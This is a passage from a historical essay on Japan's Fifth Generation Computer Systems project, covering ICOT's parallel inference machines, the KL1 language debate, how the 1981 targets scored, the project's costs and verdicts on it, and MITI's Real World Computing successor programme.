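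ICOT measured speed in reductions per second. A reduction is one step in which the machine replaces a goal with the body of a clause, and is roughly one logical inference. Each processor in PIM/p and PIM/m performed 300,000 to 600,000 reductions per second, according to ICOT's 1992 description, *Parallel Inference System*. The test program was append, a short, regular program that joins two lists, so the result is closer to a top speed than to what a large program would achieve.

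ICOT put the speed of a full 512-processor PIM/p at about 250 million reductions per second. This figure appears to be one processor's speed multiplied by 512, with no allowance for communication. When ICOT described PIMOS in *OS for Parallel Inference Machines*, the largest available configuration had 256 processors. A PIM/m of that size had a peak speed of 128 million LIPS, just above the bottom of the 1981 target range.

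ICOT also equated 250 million reductions per second with about 3.6 billion ordinary instructions per second, or some 14 instructions per reduction. The 1981 committee had assumed at least 100, so a machine could reach the target speed with far fewer instructions than expected. Append is one of the simplest inferences, and special hardware and better compilers would have reduced the count further.

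Reaching 100 million LIPS was still a 2,500-fold increase over the best Prolog speed at the time of the announcement, which Warren put at 40,000 LIPS in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* (1992). He called the increase "quite remarkable", though he noted that a KL1 inference does slightly less work than a Prolog one. A single PIM processor was about 8 to 15 times faster than the best Prolog system of the early 1980s, and the rest of the increase came from using hundreds of processors.

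Ordinary computers had improved too. Warren wrote that by 1992 advanced general-purpose processors equalled or beat the PSI. Clark said the same of $5,000 workstations, which also ran all the usual Unix software. Warren thought that commercial multiprocessors might come close to the PIMs if someone moved ICOT's software to them. Mark Stickel, an American researcher who had spent nine months at ICOT, was less sure. He argued in *Report on ICOT* (1992) that suitable large commercial machines were not quite available yet, and that the special processors did run KL1 faster than standard ones.

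Stickel nevertheless expected special processors to lose to mass-market ones on cost. Their makers had to recover development costs from a small market, while sales of mass-market processors paid for steady improvements in performance, even on tasks that did not suit them. Makers of Lisp machines had already run into this problem. Clark asked whether ICOT had needed to build five models, and wanted it to test them against a standard multiprocessor.

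ICOT did make a comparison of this kind after the main project, when its researchers had produced KLIC, a version of KL1 for Unix computers. *The Evaluation of Parallel Inference Machines* (Kumon and Hatazawa, 1994) found that when KLIC ran across several machines, its speed depended entirely on PVM, the general-purpose message-passing software it used. The PIMs had their own networks for passing messages, so special hardware could still help with communication after ordinary processors had caught up.

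### What ran on the machines

The theorem prover MGTP (Model Generation Theorem Prover) produced the clearest scientific results. It tries to build a situation in which all the given statements are true. When it derives "A or B", it splits the problem into one case where A holds and one where B holds, and it drops any case that leads to a contradiction. If every case does, the statements cannot all be true. In the example of Tom's children, MGTP could examine Bob and Liz as separate cases and drop Bob. The language it was written in had no built-in search, so MGTP's designers had in effect added one. Because the cases hardly needed to communicate, the work could be divided well among many processors.

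In *Parallel Theorem-Proving System* (1994), Ryuzo Hasegawa reported that his group at ICOT ran MGTP more than 200 times faster on a 256-processor PIM/m than on one processor. That is nearly 80% of the ideal speed-up, which is very good for an irregular problem. Stickel reported that 256 processors solved one open mathematical problem in three hours, and that a single processor would have needed a month. The month looks like an estimate that assumes perfect speed-up, since 256 times three hours is 32 days. A 200-fold speed-up would still imply 25 days on a single processor.

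The open problems concerned quasigroups. A finite quasigroup is a square table of symbols in which every symbol appears exactly once in each row and each column. Mathematicians wanted to know whether tables of certain sizes could also satisfy particular equations. *Automatic Generation of Some Results in Finite Algebra* (Fujita, Slaney and Bennett, 1993) describes using the PIMs to investigate seven such problems.

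In *prob003*, Toby Walsh later listed the open cases that MGTP and other programs had settled. They showed that no table of a type called QG5 exists at size 10 or 14, and they found tables of another type, QG6, at sizes 9 and 17. Size 18 of QG5 was still open when Walsh compiled the list. He credited the programs jointly, so the list does not show which results were MGTP's own.

Parallel hardware was not essential for solving open problems of the kind MGTP solved. Slaney, Fujita and Stickel (1995), in *Automated reasoning and exhaustive search*, applied MGTP and two other programs, DDPP and FINDER, to quasigroup problems. All three solved open cases, including FINDER, which was sequential, and the researchers used the programs to check one another's results. Hasegawa wrote that sequential systems could not prove some of the open problems MGTP had solved, which may have been true of particular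 cases.

A second version of MGTP handled problems whose statements contain variables that the program cannot fill in immediately. KL1's own variables could not represent these, so the programmers had to write the matching procedure themselves in KL1. Stickel considered the resulting slowdown serious, but thought that rewriting small parts in a lower-level language would help considerably.

HELIC-II, a legal reasoning system, applied the same approach to criminal cases. One part compared a new case with old ones and suggested legal concepts that might apply, such as a causal link between two acts. A second part, based on MGTP, applied the statutes to those suggestions and worked out the possible verdicts. Legal argument suited the machines because a case often supports several conclusions, which different processors could work out in parallel.

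ICOT first built a database machine called Delta to store data. It later moved to software, and the database system Kappa-P spread its tables across the processors of a PIM. A field in Kappa-P could hold a set of values or another table, which suited knowledge and biological data better than flat tables did.

One biology program aligned protein sequences to find the parts that related proteins share. It repeatedly divided the sequences into two groups and realigned them, with different processors trying different divisions. Another program simulated protein folding by running a search at several "temperatures" in parallel, so that hotter runs explored widely while cooler ones refined good results. Neither task involved much logical deduction, and both programs used KL1 as a general parallel language.

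The same was true of much of the circuit design software. *International Conference on Fifth Generation Computer Systems 1992 Demonstrations* (1992) lists seven systems for designing or simulating circuits. Warren found these applications interesting because most parallel computing at the time consisted of regular, repetitive arithmetic, and ICOT had shown that irregular problems could run in parallel too.

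He also pointed out that ICOT still had to show that its applications ran better than alternatives that took a similar effort to write. A good speed-up shows that a program uses many processors well, but even a slow program can have an excellent speed-up. Clark complained that ICOT had not explained how its applications worked internally in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the work.

### The argument over KL1

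Most of these assessments come from a June 1992 workshop to which ICOT invited foreign researchers who had worked with it. Shapiro, one of them, joked in *Report* (1992) that the "Logic Programming Mafia" had stood up one after another to praise the project. The researchers' criticisms deserve more weight than their compliments, because they had good reason to want ICOT to continue.

Warren's main objection was that KL1 was no longer logic programming in the original sense. A Prolog program can describe a problem, but a KL1 program at best describes a parallel procedure for solving it, and in practice programmers thought only about the procedure. He also considered KL1 too low-level for most users and too high-level to be the bottom layer of the system. MGTP's slow matching procedure supports the second criticism, that KL1 was too high-level for that role.

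He also thought ICOT had been wrong to make programmers express the parallelism themselves. He argued that few people would take the trouble unless a problem was very large, and that for very large problems they should first write the fastest possible sequential program, probably in a low-level language. For everything else, he wanted a system that found the parallelism in ordinary logic programs automatically. Other groups had some success with this idea. The Aurora and MUSE systems explored alternative branches of a Prolog search in parallel, without extra work for the programmer.

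Clark replied that ICOT had needed a language for writing an operating system, which required communicating processes. In 1983, he argued, no other logic language could both express these and offer a realistic hope of running efficiently on a multiprocessor. More declarative languages could then run on top of the language ICOT chose. He conceded that by 1992 Warren's own Andorra, which combined Prolog's search with the core of GHC, would have been a better starting point. In *Evaluation Report* (1992), Wolfgang Bibel, a German specialist in automated reasoning, similarly called KL1 the best compromise available when ICOT designed it. Stickel added that KL1 made synchronisation errors easy to avoid, an advantage Warren had not mentioned.

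*The Fifth Generation Project* (Shapiro, Warren and colleagues, 1993), in the March 1993 *Communications of the ACM*, collected personal perspectives by Fuchi, Kowalski, Furukawa, Ueda, Takashi Chikayama and others. In a 2018 retrospective, Ueda described logic programming as the project's working hypothesis, and the task as designing a language within it that could express parallel algorithms and a complete operating system. By that standard KL1 succeeded, since PIMOS worked. But that success doesn't settle Warren's question of whether the people writing knowledge-processing applications should have had to use the same language.

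Carl Hewitt, who designed the early AI language Planner, made a more basic objection in *Inconsistency Robustness for Logic Programs* (2009). He disputed Kowalski's view that "computation could be subsumed by deduction". Suppose two people try to book the last seat on a flight at the same moment. The computer has to accept one message first, and nothing in the program or its data determines which, so who gets the seat cannot be deduced. Hewitt concluded that logical deduction alone is not enough for computation in general.

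Hewitt's argument is correct about the order of messages, but GHC did not try to deduce the order. A GHC program for the booking would have one clause for each message, and the machine would commit to whichever it could use first. Each possible result would still follow logically from the program, and timing would determine which one occurred. His argument does count against the stronger claim that deduction explains everything a parallel program does, because the committed choice that made ICOT's languages practical is not deduction.

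### What survives

ICOT released its software free of charge, and a two-year follow-on project developed KLIC (Uchida, 1994, *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project*). KLIC let people run KL1 without a PIM. Parallel Prolog developed mostly outside Japan. Two Prolog systems still in use, SICStus and Ciao, grew out of that research, which the Japanese project had helped to speed up.

Shapiro considers Erlang perhaps the closest descendant of ICOT's family of languages. Erlang programs consist of many small processes that share no memory and communicate by sending messages, and a variable's value cannot change once it is set. A more direct commercial use was Virtual Places, a chat program written in a version of Concurrent Prolog. AOL bought its maker in 1995, and the program was then rewritten in C.

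In 2026 Shapiro returned to the approach with a new language, Grassroots Logic Programs, for social networks and currencies that run on users' phones without central servers. The language splits each variable into a writer, which sets the value, and a reader, which receives it (Shapiro 2026, *GLP*). Each may generally appear only once, so two processes cannot compete to set the same variable. If the writer and the reader are on different phones, setting the value sends a single message. The message can contain a new writer, which the recipient uses to reply.

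Shapiro thinks concurrent logic languages were neglected because they are hard for the average programmer. He now has a person agree on the data types and intended behaviour with an AI system, Claude, which then writes, tests and debugs the program. This has produced working versions of several of the planned platforms, and it may remove much of the burden on programmers that Warren complained of in 1992. However, GLP does not restore Prolog's search. It always takes the first clause that applies, so a direct translation of the query about Tom's children would pick Bob every time.

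## How the forecasts scored and how the project ended

By 1992 ICOT had met one of the main 1981 targets, inference speed, and partly met two others. It had built nothing to meet the targets for translation, speech and pictures. People who knew the project disagreed about whether it had failed, largely because they measured it against different promises.

Wolfgang Bibel, a German specialist in automated reasoning, objected to scoring the targets. In his *Evaluation Report* he called this the accountant's way and thought it "rather meaningless" for basic research. He believed ICOT had reached all its core milestones and had dropped some less central topics for good reasons. This is a fair defence of ICOT, which never adopted most of the figures, but the 1981 forecast can still be checked because it gave numbers and a date.

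### The 1981 targets

"Not attempted" in the table means ICOT built no system aimed at the target. Several targets had no agreed test, so some dates in the last column are approximate.

| Target | By 1992 | Evidence | First reached anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference speed | Met | Over 100 million LIPS, near the bottom of the range | 1992, by ICOT, with hundreds of parallel processors |
| Machine translation | Not attempted | Research on language, but no translation system | From about 2016 for common language pairs, with neural networks |
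| Question answering | Partly met | Demonstrations in narrow fields, such as criminal law | About 2023, with large language models |
| Dictation | Not attempted | No speech system | Vocabulary by about 1987, continuous speech by 1997, with statistical models |
| Spoken conversation | Not attempted | No speech system | About 2024, with language models trained on speech |
| Speaker identification | Not attempted | No speech system | By 1995, with statistical models of voices |
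| Picture store | Not attempted | No picture system | By 2001, with web searches that used the text near each picture |
| Knowledge base | Partly met | Working software at prototype scale | Early 1990s, but separately: commercial databases for the data, Cyc for the rules |
| Go | Missed | A program far below amateur 1 dan | About 2008, with random simulated games |
| Program synthesis | Missed | Automatic derivation of small compilers and parsers | By 2026, with language models working as agents |
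| Chip architecture | Missed | Custom processors, but far smaller ones | Mid-1990s, in ordinary microprocessors |

Dictation is the clearest evidence against the committee's method. By about 1987, five years before the project closed, IBM's experimental Tangora system handled 20,000 English words, twice the target, although the speaker had to pause after each word. Tangora used statistics from large samples of speech and text to estimate which words best fitted the sounds and the preceding words. It did not analyse meaning, which the committee had assumed a machine would have to do.

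ICOT wrote a Go program, Go Generation, but like every program of the time it was much weaker than an amateur 1 dan. Programmers then relied mainly on patterns and rules taken from human play. Programs reached 1 dan about 16 years later through Monte Carlo tree search, in which the computer plays out thousands of partly random games from each promising move and prefers the moves that win most often. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo added neural networks to this search and beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Free programs now play better than professionals.

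The committee's examples of program synthesis included language processors, and ICOT made a small start on these. Kahaner (1993), in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, relayed Koichi Furukawa's account of the method to American readers. A programmer wrote a step-by-step description of how to interpret a new language, and a technique called partial evaluation turned it into a compiler by doing in advance all the work that did not depend on the input. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that a team of its AI agents had written a C compiler of about 100,000 lines. Unlike ICOT's method, which transformed a precise description by rule, the agents had learned programming from examples.

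Translation and spoken conversation are now ordinary phone features. The systems behind them learned from huge collections of text and speech, and contain almost none of the hand-written rules that the committee proposed to count. The committee was therefore wrong about the method as well as the date, which it missed by more than 30 years for conversation. Benjamin Todd found in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) that recent AI forecasts have mostly erred the other way, by underestimating progress.

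### The programme ICOT adopted

ICOT's own goals were narrower. According to Furukawa, the project was to produce a thousand-processor prototype that reached the committee's speed range. Uchida and Fuchi, in *Preface*, added that the prototype should combine hardware and software so that people could evaluate the new technologies objectively.

| Goal | Result by 1992 |
|---|---|
| Workstation running at 30,000 LIPS | Met |
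| Parallel machine running at 100 million LIPS | Met |
| Parallel machine running at 1 billion LIPS | Missed |
| A thousand processors in one machine | Partly met: the largest design had 512 |
| Operating system in a logic language | Met |
| Knowledge base software | Partly met: it worked but needed more testing |
| Applications | Partly met: demonstrations only |

This record is much better, and the speed result is its strongest part. Warren called it an "outstanding accomplishment" that hindsight should not diminish. Furukawa expected that by 2000 a machine in one large cabinet could reach the remaining goal of 1 billion LIPS.

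ICOT had stated its narrower aims in public well before the project ended. In October 1989 it showed a 16-processor machine, about the size of two refrigerators, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. The Los Angeles Times' *'Fifth-Generation Computer' Makes U.S. Debut* noted that the machine did not talk. Fuchi told the reporters that the main goal was now parallel processing and the programming for it, not language comprehension. Ewing Lusk of Argonne thought the project was "pretty much on track", which was true of the research. But the project was behind its original announcement, as Chris Mead, who edited a newsletter on Japanese technology, pointed out. The largest machine so far had 64 processors, and the Japanese had promised 1,000.

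### June 1992

ICOT presented its final results at a conference in Tokyo on 1–5 June 1992. The institute had grown to about 200 researchers, including foreign visitors, according to Michard (1992).

The workshop for foreign researchers took place behind closed doors at the conference hotel on the evening of 3 June. ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992) lists ten foreign speakers with ten minutes each, a buffet, and then a talk by a MITI official on giving the software away. Speaker after speaker urged the MITI officials to keep ICOT going, and Shapiro (1992) compared the event to "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against them. Shapiro himself warned that the software would die without the institute's support.

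On 5 June, under the headline "'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost Generation", the New York Times reported that the project was "fizzling to a close". Watkins reproduces the text in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. According to the newspaper, the project had missed many of its goals and had not produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. The newspaper treated the fact that the software was free, even to foreigners, as a sign of how little commercial value remained. Fuchi replied that critics had called the project "too reckless" ten years earlier and now blamed it for failing "to achieve such grand goals".

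The newspaper's interpretation of the free software release was only partly fair. Releasing the software for free fitted the original plan to share results abroad, as Shapiro pointed out. But few people could use it, because most of the programs ran only on ICOT's own machines. A version of KL1 ran on Unix computers but was too slow for large programs.

MITI had already extended the project's final stage from three years to four, so that ICOT could evaluate and improve the system until March 1993. The follow-on project then developed KLIC. ICOT scheduled a version for single-processor machines for September 1993 and one for parallel machines for the second quarter of 1994. The follow-on project did useful maintenance but attracted little publicity, and it ended in March 1995.

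### What it cost

MITI budgeted about 8 billion yen for the first three years, 22 billion for the next four, 21 billion for 1989 to 1991 and an estimated 3.6 billion for 1992, or roughly 54 billion yen over 11 years. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the total as 54.15 billion yen, or $416.54 million, an implied rate of 130 yen to the dollar.

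The New York Times put the cost at $400 million, which is close to what the 51 billion yen budgeted up to March 1992 was worth at the same rate. Some later accounts give just under 57 billion yen for 1982 to 1994, and the difference probably covers part of the follow-on work. The dollar figures are unreliable because the exchange rate changed so much. A dollar bought about 250 yen in 1982 and about half as much in 1992, so Ishikawa's total would have been worth only about $220 million at the earlier rate.

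The government provided all of this money. Feigenbaum and McCorduck had expected industry to match or double it, but the companies mainly contributed staff. The Los Angeles Times had called the project a "multibillion-dollar effort", which overstated its cost several times over.

### The verdicts

The official Japanese judgement was restrained. Yuji Yamadori, a director of JIPDEC, wrote in 1993 that the project had achieved its objectives "to a certain extent". The foreign researchers whom ICOT invited were warmer. Shapiro thought the project had "fully achieved" the two goals in his early trip report, which were integrated systems and national prestige. He added that the applications had shown that logic programming was practical, but not that it was better than the alternatives. He thought the applications suffered from an artificial setting, and proposed grants of about 10 million yen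 a year for outside groups with real problems to solve.

Philip Treleaven, a British computer scientist who had worked briefly at ICOT, called the project a "major success". In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, he credited it with pushing Japanese companies to move major resources into software, so that their software industry overtook Europe's during the 1980s. This probably gives the project too much credit. In *Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology*, Cusumano (1989) traced the companies' methods to "software factories" they had set up between the late 1960s and the late 1970s, before the project began.

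Hervé Gallaire had led a similar laboratory, ECRC, for the European computer makers Bull, ICL and Siemens, so he was better placed than most to judge what ICOT could have done. In *Report on FGCS Project*, he praised the science and wrote that he had never believed in large parts of the "grand plan", but he had expected someone to be using the technology by 1992. He found few real applications and was disappointed that the Japanese manufacturers, which had supplied staff and built the machines, were not adopting it. He suggested that ICOT write an ordinary program, such as a payroll package, and compare the cost with conventional methods.

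Feigenbaum, whose 1983 book had done much to raise expectations, reached a similar conclusion in a survey with Howard Shrobe ten years later. They called KL1 an excellent system for logic programming on parallel machines and put the measured speed at 150 million inferences per second, within the planned range. But the project had not given customers a stream of useful applications and had relied on a language outside the mainstream, so the manufacturers had become disenchanted. In 1992 Bibel had put the economic impact at "probably close to zero", though he thought it was too early to judge basic research that way.

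Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argued that the project should not be judged by commercial results, because stronger industrial competitiveness "was never the goal". In their view, it succeeded in its primary aim of publicly funded research for the benefit of the international community. They also studied the project with the economist Hiroyuki Odagiri.

The 1981 report does not support the word "never". JIPDEC's committee listed four roles for computers in the 1990s, one of which was to meet international competition and contribute to international cooperation. It wrote that Japan had to be both competitive and cooperative in databases, translation, intelligent robots and computer-aided design. It also expected the project to help Japan's computer industry develop more creative technology.

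A weaker version of their defence holds. Fuchi told Creative Computing (1984) that short-term benefits did not require a national project, because compancould pursue them on their own. ICOT therefore did not break a promise by lacking products in 1992. But the committee did want longer-term industrial benefits, and by that standard the manufacturers' loss of interest counts against the project.

The Tokyo Weekender counts 382 patents, 2,371 technical reports and memoranda, and 100 free software packages from the project. These figures show that ICOT worked hard and published openly, but they don't measure how much of its work people used.

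### Explanations for the misses

The most common explanation, which Warren, Stickel and Bibel all raised, is that general-purpose processors were overtaking specialised machines. This explains well why nobody bought inference machines, but not the missing abilities, because people could not make the cheaper processors converse or play good Go in 1992 either.

The committee was partly right to blame slow computers. A single AI chip now performs about a thousand trillion simple arithmetic operations per second. That is roughly a thousand times the top of the 1981 range, when the range is converted into ordinary instructions per second. But researchers used most of the extra speed to train programs on examples and, in Go, to play simulated games. The committee had meant to use it to draw conclusions from knowledge people had written down.

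That reliance on written knowledge best explains the misses in language and speech. The committee included learning in its final target for the knowledge base, but it measured progress by the number of rules, most of which people had to write. Treleaven (1992), in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, replied that there had been no alternative to logic in 1982, since neural networks were "a good seven years away". This is reasonable for the project as a whole but too generous for speech, because IBM had been working on statistical speech recognition since the 1970s.

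Many rows of the table read "not attempted" because ICOT decided early to drop speech, translation and pictures. The decision probably made little difference to the result, since DARPA kept similar goals in Strategic Computing and also fell short. Dropping this work let ICOT finish its parallel machines, but it also left the institute with little reason to notice how well statistical methods were doing.

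Warren put more weight on the ten-year plan. He thought MITI had set up a research project as if it were industrial development, with fixed phases, milestones and hardware deliveries that left little room to change direction. He also understood that ICOT could not choose most of the staff the companies lent it.

MITI had run into this problem before. Between 1976 and 1981 it gave 17 companies 7.5 billion yen to automate software production. They wrote tools for PL/I, which few programmers adopted, and designed them for batch processing, in which a programmer submits a job and waits for the result. By the time the project ended, programmers preferred to work interactively at terminals. Cusumano concluded that the project could have changed course with more flexible planning.

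ICOT did adapt in one respect, replacing Prolog with a committed-choice language when it found that Prolog did not suit parallel machines. But it went on building special hardware for the new language while ordinary processors caught up. The rigid plan therefore helps explain why the machines went unsold. Even a flexible plan would probably not have produced natural conversation with computers by 1992, because nobody knew how to achieve it.

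### The Real World Computing Program

MITI's next ten-year computing programme, the Real World Computing Program, ran from 1992 to 2002. It aimed to develop machines that could handle incomplete, ambiguous and changing information, such as speech in a noisy room or a partly hidden object. Its researchers worked on neural networks, pattern recognition, parallel computers and optical devices.

The new aims amounted to an admission that logic was not enough. A logic program cannot start until someone has clearly stated the facts and rules, and a camera or microphone supplies neither. A neural network can learn from examples to recognise a face or a word, even if nobody can write down a rule for doing so. The programme returned to abilities that the 1981 committee had wanted and ICOT had set aside.

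It also returned to earlier work by MITI, which had spent about 22 billion yen from 1971 to 1980 on a project to recognise patterns such as handwritten characters. Cusumano found that this project helped the companies more than most of MITI's software projects did, and contributed to products such as post office machines that read addresses.

MITI changed its planning much less than its technology. Treleaven, who admired the original plan, thought the successor programme's plan would be almost identical if one replaced "logic" with "neural networks" throughout. The new programme did change its approach to hardware. Its best-known system software, SCore, joined ordinary personal computers into parallel machines, which avoided the expense of developing a special processor. The choice of neural networks proved sound but early, as the programme closed ten years before a network trained on graphics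 chips, which manufacturers had developed for video games, made the breakthrough in image recognition.
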